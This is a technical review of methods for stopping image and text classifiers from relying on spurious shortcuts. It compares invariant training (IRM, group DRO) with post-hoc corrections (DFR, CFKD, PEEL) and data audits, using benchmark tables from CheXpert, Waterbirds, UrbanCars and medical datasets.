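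*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares IRM and group DRO when the designer knows only some of the relevant groups. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, for example, the methods had labels for either race or gender, and the test measured accuracy on the combination of race and gender where each method did worst. On CivilComments, they had labels for mentions of one identity, and the test covered all identities. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The second row shows a simpler method that retrains the classifier with balanced classes and no group labels in training.

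| Known attribute | CheXpert, race | CheXpert, gender | Comments, Black | Comments, LGBTQ | Comments, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Balanced classes | 71.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 71.4 | 71.3 | 67.0 | 64.4 | 63.6 |

IRM does better than group DRO in every column of the table, but by at most 1.8 points. Results for each method varied between runs by about 7 points on CheXpert and 2 to 4 on CivilComments, so the table is not grounds for preferring either method. On the CheXpert X-rays, balancing the classes alone produced the whole improvement, so neither method's use of group labels seems to have added anything.

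Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a limit on group DRO when some groups are left out. For at least one group, leaving it out means that either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them is worse than ordinary training for the omitted group. An omitted group does not necessarily suffer, but a designer cannot count on group DRO to protect it.

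### What the designer has to supply

| | Information about the training data | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | Environments in which the shortcut varies and the core relation does not | λ, and a way to choose it |
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Weight penalty or stopping time, and C |
| Adversarial removal | The value of the unwanted attribute | The second classifier, λ and any cap on its gradient |
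| Feature sieve | None about the shortcut | Where to attach the extra classifier and how often to erase |
| BAdd | A network that recognises the attribute, or labels to train one | Where to add its features |

Much data comes with a record of where or when someone collected it, so environments seem the easiest of these requirements to meet, but the data has to be divided in the right way. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't reveal which features are unstable. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find.

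Treating each hospital as an environment can lead IRM to keep a shortcut that the designer wanted to remove. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. The same signs of disease therefore imply a much higher probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and no single head that uses only those signs can be optimal at both hospitals. If the representation also identifies the hospital, one head can be optimal at both by adding a fixed amount to the score for Mount Sinai, so IRM's condition would favour keeping that information. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the class proportions equal across environments. A hospital's developers would have to resample their images in the same way before training.

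## Does removing one shortcut make a network lean on another?

Most of the methods so far target a single known shortcut, but real images often contain several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that correcting for one shortcut can make a network less accurate on images where another is misleading.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars from cut-out photographs. Each image shows a car in the centre, a second object to its right and a background. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans) from country cars (such as trucks). The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore fail to match the car in the same image only 0.25% of the time, or in 20 out of 8,000 images.

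Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects those rare images, so the team also reported gaps. A gap is the accuracy on one kind of image minus the average accuracy on data like the training data. The table gives gaps in percentage points.

| Method and shortcut labels used in training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no labels | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
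| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DFR, background labels | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR, object labels | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| DFR, both | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

With labels for only one shortcut, group DRO nearly closed that shortcut's gap but more than doubled the other shortcut's gap. DFR, which retrains only the head, showed the same pattern more weakly. However, accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead rose with all four label-based methods tested, whichever shortcut had labels.

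Guessing the labels did not solve the problem. EIIL infers environments from a partly trained network. It left an object gap of 24.7 points when that network was trained for one epoch, and a background gap of 21.5 points when it was trained for two. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. A partly trained network therefore tends to reveal whichever shortcut it relies on most at that point in training.

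The team also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The evidence that reducing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker here. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training and by 36 points after training meant to reduce reliance on texture. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three images.

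### Training on edited inputs

Another way to correct a shortcut is to change the suspected feature in the training images and keep the label. If the background is randomized, for example, it agrees with the label half the time, so it gets no weight, as in DFR's balanced set. This requires no group labels, but someone has to know what to edit and how to do so without altering the core feature. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate head for each kind of edit and combines the heads according to which kind of change a new image seems to show. On UrbanCars, it reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

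*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses the trained classifier to find out what to edit. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a four-step loop.

1. An image generator alters each training image slightly until the classifier predicts another class. The result is called a *counterfactual*.
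2. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two images and judges whether the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the classifier reacted to something irrelevant. The altered image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the loop repeats. The final version is the one with the highest *feedback accuracy*, the share of its counterfactuals in which the class really changed.

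One application is sorting ovarian follicles in rat tissue into "primordial" and "growing". The classes are defined by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. If enlarging a primordial follicle changes the prediction, the altered image becomes a new example of a large primordial follicle, a group with only 155 of the 1,507 images. Delzer and Bender explain that counterfactuals in which the actual class changed would mostly add to groups that are already large. An earlier paper, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), reports that after three rounds of 100 counterfactuals with a human teacher, the counterfactuals altered the cells instead of the size.

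CFKD depends on the teacher's judgement. When Bender and colleagues replaced it with random answers on a synthetic task, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The results also depend on the generator. On tissue slides from several hospitals, CFKD raised average accuracy across the groups from 55.3% to 78.7% with the team's preferred generator, but three older generators gave between 48.4% and 55.3%.

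Since the teacher can reject any irrelevant change, CFKD should be able to correct several shortcuts without being given a list of them. The evidence is indirect, because each test dataset was designed around one main shortcut. CFKD still helped when the planted shortcut had no correlation with the label, which suggests that it corrected others.

### An additive rule for several shortcuts

Alavi developed a theory of when correcting one shortcut hurts a group. It calls a shortcut *covered* if the edits randomise it in every training image. Each feature has a strength s. For logistic regression with unlimited data, this is the log-odds from the two-feature example at the start, log(p/(1 − p)). For the maximum-margin solution on noise-free data, it is the square of the feature's magnitude. Alavi proves that, in both cases, a linear classifier gets a group right exactly when this margin is positive:

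margin = s(core) + Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that disagree)

Suppose the core feature has a strength of 2 and two shortcuts have strengths of 3 and 2, all measured in log-odds. The core feature and the weaker shortcut then each agree with the label in about 88% of examples, and the stronger shortcut in about 95%. The table gives the margins.

| Shortcuts that mislead | None covered | Second covered | First covered | Both covered |
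|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| First only | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second only | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

When only the first shortcut is misleading, the margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the classifier is right. Covering the second shortcut lowers this margin to −1, which makes the classifier wrong, but it also raises the worst margin over all groups from −3 to −1. This matches the UrbanCars results, where accuracy fell on one kind of image and rose on the images where both cues are misleading. In general, covering a shortcut makes the classifier wrong on a group if the shortcut agrees with the label there and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength.

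The classifier in this example does not rely more on the first shortcut, whose strength stays at 3. The group has only lost the second shortcut, which happened to help it. Real networks may also shift their reliance from one shortcut to another. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers trained with both a background shortcut and a watermark relied less on the background than those trained with the background shortcut alone. If features compete in this way, removing the watermark could increase reliance on the background. The logistic version of the theory does not allow for this effect.

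Covering some of the shortcuts is enough if the core feature is stronger than all the uncovered ones together. Covering the strongest first means covering the fewest. In the table, covering only the first shortcut leaves a tie, which counts as an error, but a core strength of 2.1 would have broken the tie. In *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) had already proposed identifying the relevant shortcuts before removing them.

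### How many bad edits can training tolerate?

An editor may accidentally change the bird along with the background, and an automatic check may miss it. The image then shows a landbird with the label "waterbird", which makes the core feature look less reliable. Let p be how often the core feature agrees with the label, and R the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts. With equally common classes, logistic regression still gets every group right as long as the share δ of such bad edits satisfies

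δ < (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R))

If only one shortcut is uncovered, σ(R) is the fraction of examples in which that shortcut agrees with the label. If p is 0.95 and the shortcut agrees in 90% of examples, the limit is 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. If it agrees in 80%, the limit is 16.7%. If every shortcut is covered, the limit is 50%. Unequal class sizes lower these limits.

The maximum-margin solution can be far more fragile. If the data are noise-free and an uncovered watermark always matches the label, a single bad edit can make the classifier ignore the bird, because the watermark is then the only feature that predicts the label correctly on every training image. In Alavi's simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Penalizing large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits.

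### PEEL and its tests

Alavi turned the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn).

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to held-out images and measure how much the classifier's score changes. Keep the kinds that change it more than harmless edits such as flipping the image.
3. Inspect a sample of each remaining kind, and discard those that too often alter the core feature.
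4. Retrain on edited images, then repeat until no new kind of edit stands out.

Step 2 measures scores because predictions may not change when several shortcuts support the same answer. In a test with eight shortcuts, checking for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score test found all eight.

The theory was almost exact in simulations that met its assumptions. The rule differed from the fitted classifiers on 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, and the limit on bad edits was accurate to within 0.01. Editing only half the training examples left some weight on the covered shortcuts, and just 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

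Alavi next tested a deep network, adding four shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern), each matching the label 95% of the time. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 was 99.2% accurate on similar data and 0.0% accurate on the worst group. PEEL raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had pointed to the correct label and another shortcut still pointed to the wrong one.

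Two predictions were less successful. Accuracy should have stayed the same in groups where only the covered shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer, but it fell by 8.5 points, because the network sometimes misjudged the animal and the other shortcuts had been correcting those errors. Bad edits also reduced accuracy gradually, whereas the linear theory predicted a sharp threshold.

On Waterbirds images with an added watermark, the Whac-a-Mole effect was smaller. When the background was covered, accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But when 5% of the edits also swapped the bird, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10% for such edits, and reached the more accurate figure of 3% only after correcting for unequal class sizes.

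Another version looks for shortcuts in the network's mistakes. AI models caption the images the network gets wrong and those it is most confident about, then turn the differences between the two sets into candidate edits. The table compares this version's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with exact edits and with edits from an image generator. The Spawrious dataset shows dog breeds in misleading locations.

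| | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 92.2 (DFR) |
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 | 89.6 (DFR) |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 86.9 (DFR) |
| CelebA | 44.8 | – | 42.8 | 89.9 (DFR) |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | – | 73.2 | 80.1 (group DRO) |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | – | 46.5 | 44.1 (DFR) |

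Exact edits beat every method that uses group labels, but they are possible only because these images are composites whose parts are available separately. Generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of six cases. They rarely damaged the bird or car, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type. ShortcutProbe, which refits the head and also needs no group labels, did better than generated edits on Waterbirds (85.6%), UrbanCars (88.5%) and CelebA (82.4%).

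DFR also did much better on UrbanCars in Alavi's tests than in Li and colleagues' tests, with a gap of 3.6 points rather than 45.2 when both cues mislead. Alavi fitted the head to balanced validation images, whereas Li and colleagues apparently used training images, which the network had already fitted.

### Correcting several labelled attributes at once

If labels exist for every shortcut, a method can correct them together. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, extend the idea behind BAdd. They train one extra network per biased attribute and add its features bⱼ to the main representation h, giving more weight to those that resemble h. They then drop the extra networks and fine-tune with the penalty

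λ Σⱼ (∇ₕL · lⱼ)², where lⱼ = bⱼ − [(h·bⱼ)/(h·h)] h

This penalty resembles RR-ClArC's, but uses a separate direction for each image and attribute. With λ = 0.01, it only discourages sensitivity, although Dwivedi and colleagues call the resulting invariance provable. It also leaves out any part of bⱼ that points along h.

In one test, the colour of the digit and the colour of the background each matched the label in 99% of training images. Accuracy on unbiased test images was 25.5% after ordinary training, 69.5% with BAdd and 74.6% with the new method. In another test, networks predicted gender from CelebA portraits, with lipstick and heavy makeup as the spurious features. Accuracy on people who did not fit the pattern rose from 89.1% to 94.5% for lipstick and from 84.7% to 92.0% for makeup, so improving one did not worsen the other. But lipstick and heavy makeup are closely related, which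 probably made it easier to correct for both.

Language models show similar side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) finds that reducing one kind of stereotype often increases others. It suggests models may represent some biases, such as racial and religious ones, in ways that are hard to separate.

### From edited images to removed directions

Part of the additive rule applies to representations because the rule describes a linear score. Suppose h = (c, s₁, s₂) and the head computes 2c + 3s₁ + 2s₂, as in the earlier example. Setting s₂ to zero gives the same margins as covering the second shortcut. Removing a perfectly isolated direction can therefore make the network misclassify a group it previously classified correctly, for the same reason.

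Erasers fitted to biased data behave differently because the features are correlated. If errors in the three features are independent given the label, LEACE turns h into (c − 0.58s₂, s₁ − 0.69s₂, 0), and the old head's score becomes 2c + 3s₁ − 3.23s₂. TC-LEACE, the variant that erases within each class, replaces s₂ with its best linear prediction from the other two features, so the score becomes 2.40c + 4.10s₁.

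| Shortcuts that mislead | Original | s₂ set to zero | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 | 5 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| First only | 1 | −1 | −4.2 | −1.7 |
| Second only | 3 | 5 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | 2.2 | −1.7 |

LEACE lowers the worst margin from −3 to −4.2, but covering a shortcut with exact edits cannot lower it in Alavi's model. TC-LEACE makes the classifier rely more on the other shortcut, whose weight rises from 3 to 4.1. Refitting the head afterward, even on the biased data, returns the weights to 2 and 3 and makes the margins equal to those from exact edits.

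The theory also assumes that the classifier can use the core feature at full strength. Alavi tested this by retraining only the head on edited images. On Waterbirds with a watermark, with a network pretrained on ImageNet, head retraining reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 98.2% for retraining the whole network. On the cat and dog images with four shortcuts, it reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3%. That network had learned only from biased images, and its representation contained too little information about the animals for a new head to use.

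## Is it better to correct a trained network or to train for invariance, and what does each cost?

On the standard benchmarks, correcting a trained network gives about the same worst-group accuracy as training for invariance, and it usually takes less compute. DFR, which refits only the head, came within about three points of group DRO on all four datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues used. But these benchmarks provide many held-out examples of rare groups. Waterbirds, for example, has more than a hundred from its rarest group. The choice of method matters much more when only a handful of such examples are available.

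### Corrections with almost no exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender tested five corrections with just eight training images and two validation images in most of the rare groups. They used five image datasets:

- Squares, artificial images in which the brightness of a small square is the core feature and the brightness of the background is spurious;
- CelebA portraits of people smiling or not, with the opacity of an added watermark as the spurious feature;
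- CelebA portraits of people with blond or other hair, with gender as the spurious feature;
- Camelyon17, tissue images with or without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour;
- the ovarian follicles described earlier, with size as the spurious feature.

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric version, it is evenly split in one class and takes a single value in 98% of the other, which leaves one rare group instead of two. They used the 1,507 follicle images unchanged, giving nine settings in total.

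In each setting, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and applied every correction to that same network. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested P-ClArC, which projects out the spurious feature's direction, RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to that direction, and CFKD, which adds generated images to correct the classifier's reactions to irrelevant changes. All except CFKD used the true group labels. The main measure was group-averaged accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. Averaging the published results over the nine settings gives these percentages:

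| | Group-averaged accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest group-averaged accuracy in six settings. RR-ClArC beat it on asymmetric Squares and symmetric Camelyon17. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the order was nearly reversed. DFR reached 81.8%, P-ClArC 81.5% and group DRO 81.0%, while CFKD stayed at the original 75.4% and RR-ClArC fell to 75.1%. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy there, from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because it takes a specialist to judge whether a generated tissue image is realistic.

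This study did not directly compare the two families of methods. It applied group DRO to networks that were already trained and biased, and did not include IRM. Seven of the nine networks already classified every training image correctly, which left very little loss for group DRO to reduce.

DFR had the same problem. Its developers recommend fitting the head to held-out images, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and used 32 training images, eight per group. The follicle data provided 93 images per group, and the original network classified only 81.6% of them correctly. DFR raised group-averaged accuracy on that dataset from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. DFR's low average therefore reflects the lack of suitable data more than a weakness in refitting the head.

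The CFKD results support this reading. In this study, CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer of the same network, but on symmetric Squares CFKD reached 94.5% and DFR 52.1%. The representation must have contained the core feature, and DFR lacked the examples to teach the last layer to use it. Delzer and Bender suggest instead that DFR did badly on Squares because simple features are easier to separate in earlier layers, but this is unlikely because CFKD succeeded without changing those layers.

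Unlike the other methods, CFKD had the help of a teacher network trained on balanced data. The teacher evaluated four generated images for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 per dataset. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 11 hours. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

The settings were also hard to choose. With two validation images in a rare group, a single image changes the group-averaged accuracy by 12.5 points. A network that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of getting both images right, so a long search will turn up networks that did so by luck. On the asymmetric hair-colour data, P-ClArC had its highest validation accuracy with the projection after layer 1, but its highest test accuracy with the projection after layer 6. RR-ClArC was the most vulnerable to this problem,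 since its penalty strength ranged from 0.1 to 10 million and small changes had large effects. DFR and group DRO are somewhat less vulnerable because they have few settings to choose.

### Comparisons that include both families

Gourabathina and colleagues tested DFR alongside IRM and group DRO in the experiments described earlier, where the designer knows only one of the relevant attributes. They also tested MARLA, their own correction to the head, which needs no group labels for training. MARLA gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigned to the true label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. MARLA then finds the k directions in which the weighted representations vary most, puts them in the columns of a matrix V, and learns a small matrix A that corrects the class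 scores:

new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀh

The table averages the results over the choice of known attribute. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, in per cent.

| | CheXpert X-rays | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.7 / 88.6 | 48.0 / 92.3 |
| DFR | 63.7 / 72.3 | 64.9 / 90.0 |
| MARLA | 73.4 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 89.9 |
| Group DRO | 69.8 / 80.9 | 64.3 / 89.4 |
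| IRM | 71.4 / 81.0 | 65.0 / 89.9 |

On the comments, DFR, group DRO and IRM were within a point of one another. On the X-rays, DFR had lower worst-group accuracy and lost about twice as much average accuracy, but its worst-group results varied by about 11 points between runs. MARLA led IRM by one or two points, also within the variation between runs. These results do not favour either family.

IRM did far worse on records of heart patients. With age as the known attribute, its worst-group accuracy was 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training. But accuracy also dropped, to 52.3%, with Mixup, a general data-augmentation method that doesn't use environments, so the training setup was probably at fault.

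Neither DFR nor group DRO consistently wins on the standard benchmarks. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collects worst-group accuracies from earlier papers, in which DFR leads group DRO on Waterbirds (92.1% to 90.7%) but trails it on CelebA (86.9% to 89.3%). When Lu and Ji ran both methods, DFR led by 17 points on Waterbirds, and the two were within a point of each other on CelebA and on dog photographs.

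A comparison that runs every method under one protocol can still be unfair. In *VB-Mitigator*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) tested twelve training methods but no corrections to finished networks. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 66.4% on Waterbirds, 48.9% on CelebA and 20.0% on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. They attribute the UrbanCars result to the second shortcut. However, they trained with a weight penalty of 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that group DRO needs either a penalty thousands of times larger or early stopping.

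Other training methods did much better in the same tests. BAdd, which supplies the shortcut's features during training so the network doesn't have to learn them, reached 94.0%, 89.0% and 84.6%. MAVias, which uses general-purpose image-tagging models to list possible shortcuts, reached 95.9%, 84.9% and 80.8% without labels for the shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues had developed both methods, but the gap still shows that group DRO's results are a poor measure of what invariant training can do.

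### What each approach costs

The table sets out the main costs. The computation figures come from Delzer and Bender, whose training sets had about 800 images.

| | Correcting a trained network | Training for invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | A held-out set for DFR, a labelled sample for P-ClArC, none for CFKD | The group of every training example for group DRO, its environment for IRM |
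| Minority examples for tuning | Few settings for DFR, many for RR-ClArC | Weight penalty, stopping time and C for group DRO, λ for IRM |
| Access to training data | Not needed for DFR or P-ClArC if other labelled data exist | All of it |
| Computation | DFR: a few epochs. P-ClArC: up to 25. RR-ClArC: sometimes over 200. CFKD: also an image generator | Group DRO, starting from a trained network: several hundred to over 1,000 epochs |
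| Changes to architecture or loss | None for DFR, a fixed layer for P-ClArC, a penalty for RR-ClArC | Group weights for group DRO, a penalty for IRM, a second classifier for adversarial removal |
| Extra cost per prediction | None for DFR, one projection for P-ClArC | None |
| Loss of average accuracy | DFR: 0.7 to 4.9 points | Group DRO: 1.4 to 4.6 points. IRM: 2.2 to 11.7 |

The clearest difference is in the labels each method needs. In the original Waterbirds experiment, DFR needed group labels for a set about a quarter the size of the training set, while Group DRO needed them for the whole training set and a validation set. IRM needs suitable environments but no labels for the shortcut itself.

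Both families of methods need minority examples, and a method that uses fewer labels in training still needs them for tuning. On the coloured digits, IRM lost its advantage over ordinary training when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned it without images from the test environment. A developer who cannot tell a good setting from a bad one may be better off with a method that has few settings to tune.

Computing time depends on how many settings are searched as well as on the method. A single P-ClArC correction took one to two minutes, but Delzer and Bender tried 156 combinations, which took roughly three to five hours. These covered 13 layers, two classes, two ways of finding the direction and three ways of pooling the activations (maximum, mean or none). None of their group DRO runs took more than two hours. With RR-ClArC, each epoch took 10% to 100% longer and there were more settings to search.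 Delzer and Bender do not give a running time for CFKD, but they found that it needed the most computing because it trains an image generator and then uses it on every image.

Their figures for group DRO probably overstate the compute it usually needs, since the method had to undo a bias that the network had already learned. Group DRO adds less than 5% to training time when used from the start, so invariant training can require little extra compute for someone who has to train a network anyway. For someone with a large finished model, refitting the head takes far less compute than invariant training, because the earlier layers need to process each held-out example only once.

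Both approaches usually add almost no compute at prediction time. Group DRO and IRM produce an ordinary network, and a developer can merge MARLA's correction into a linear head. Corrections that use a nonlinear eraser or a sparse autoencoder do add compute, because the eraser or autoencoder has to run on every input.

The ranges for average accuracy come from different experiments. Those for DFR and group DRO are from Kirichenko and colleagues' four benchmarks, where the mean drops were similar, at 3.4 points for DFR and 2.9 for group DRO. The range for IRM is from Grunenwald and colleagues' tests with shortcuts planted in text. Drops can be much larger, as on the CheXpert X-rays, where DFR lowered average accuracy by 16 points.

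### Finding and labelling the shortcut

Finding the shortcut and labelling examples of it is the easiest work to overlook, because benchmarks come with group labels that a hospital with a faulty classifier usually lacks at the start. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the heatmap-clustering method mentioned earlier, is meant to supply these labels in four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. The values of all the pixels add up to the score.
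2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are. For heatmaps mᵢ and mⱼ that are near neighbours, the similarity is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²/2σ²). For all other pairs it is zero.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and their row sums on the diagonal of a matrix D. Find the eigenvectors of L = I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. Each image has one entry in each eigenvector, and these entries become its new coordinates.
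4. Look for clusters in the new coordinates, and have a person inspect each cluster to see what the network relied on.

The eigenvectors are useful because they place similar heatmaps close together. If the heatmaps formed two connected sets with no similarity between them, L would have two zero eigenvalues, and one could choose eigenvectors for them that are constant within each set. All the images in a set would then map to the same point. In a test where half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white, SpRAy separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

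The quality of the labels depended heavily on the shortcut. They were nearly perfect for background brightness in Squares. SpRAy assigned 30 portraits to the group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only six (20%) belonged there. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for gender.

Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so after trying many settings, Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the coordinates. They also knew which shortcut to look for, which a developer with a new dataset would not.

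In some of the failures, SpRAy may have found real shortcuts. In the tissue images, it separated out a few with a black bar across them, and the bar occurred in only one class. In the hair-colour portraits, it grouped people by the colour of the background. The team could not check whether these features were real shortcuts because it had no labels for them.

The next table shows how much imperfect labels weakened the corrections. It gives group-averaged accuracy (%) over the five settings where SpRAy's labels were good enough to use.

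| | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1 | 75.8 |

The uncorrected networks averaged 63.7% in these settings, and CFKD, which needs no group labels, averaged 85.0%. The losses of one to four points understate the problem, because the averages leave out the four settings where SpRAy failed.

Wrong labels can also do harm when a developer selects which corrected network to use. On the watermarked portraits, they lowered RR-ClArC's accuracy from 68.7% to 57.0%. Yet one of the 20 corrected networks with the best validation scores did about as well on the test images as the network chosen with true labels, so the correction had worked, but the mislabelled validation images had led to the wrong choice. A developer with limited time for labelling should therefore check the validation examples by hand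 first.

### Auditing the data before training

A dataset's records can point to likely shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for finding them, developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It gives every recorded attribute two scores.

*Utility* measures how informative the attribute is about the label, using their mutual information, adjusted for chance and scaled so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1. *Detectability* measures how much of the attribute a network can recover from the input. The team trains a network to predict the attribute, then computes the mutual information between the true and predicted values on held-out examples. An attribute needs both utility and detectability to serve as a shortcut. For example, a patient's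 insurance type might predict a disease, but an image classifier cannot use it if the image contains no information about it.

If a disease changes the image, a network might predict the attribute by recognising the disease. G-AUDIT avoids this by training a separate attribute predictor for each class. It skips this step when the input causes the label instead, because looking within one class could then create false associations. For example, among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

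The team applied G-AUDIT to 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant.

| | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-scoring attributes describe the image rather than the patient. The team had resized all images to the same dimensions, so the original height and width are probably proxies for the camera or clinic, which leave other traces in the images.

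A utility of 0.05 means that an evenly split attribute with two values matches the label about 63% of the time. To find out how much such a link could hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained classifiers with the mark at different levels of utility, and tested them with the link between mark and label reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the top attributes, the AUC was about 0.2 lower on the reversed images. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was always visible and real correlations seldom reverse completely.

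G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks on recognising stigmatising language in 5,201 passages from medical records, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. An earlier version for images only, *Data AUDIT* (2023), could identify nearly invisible artifacts that bias a classifier.

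G-AUDIT can score only attributes that someone has recorded. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, gives the example of rulers that appear in photographs from a cancer clinic. The tool might flag the clinic, but it would flag the ruler only if someone had recorded which photographs contain one. A genuine symptom can also score high on both measures, so an expert still has to decide which attributes are spurious. A low utility score does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups, which matters here for skin colour.

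With five rounds of cross-validation, the audit would also need 70 short training runs to cover seven attributes and two classes. But if it flags a recorded attribute, the records already contain the labels that DFR or group DRO needs. Unlike the audit, SpRAy can find a shortcut that nobody recorded, but it needs a trained network, and someone still has to do the labelling.

### When to correct, when to retrain, and when to do both

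Correction is the natural choice when a network already exists, its representation contains the core feature, and the held-out data include examples where the shortcut fails. The developer can test whether the representation contains the core feature, with little compute, by fitting a new head to balanced held-out data. If worst-group accuracy is then high enough, there is little reason to retrain the rest of the network.

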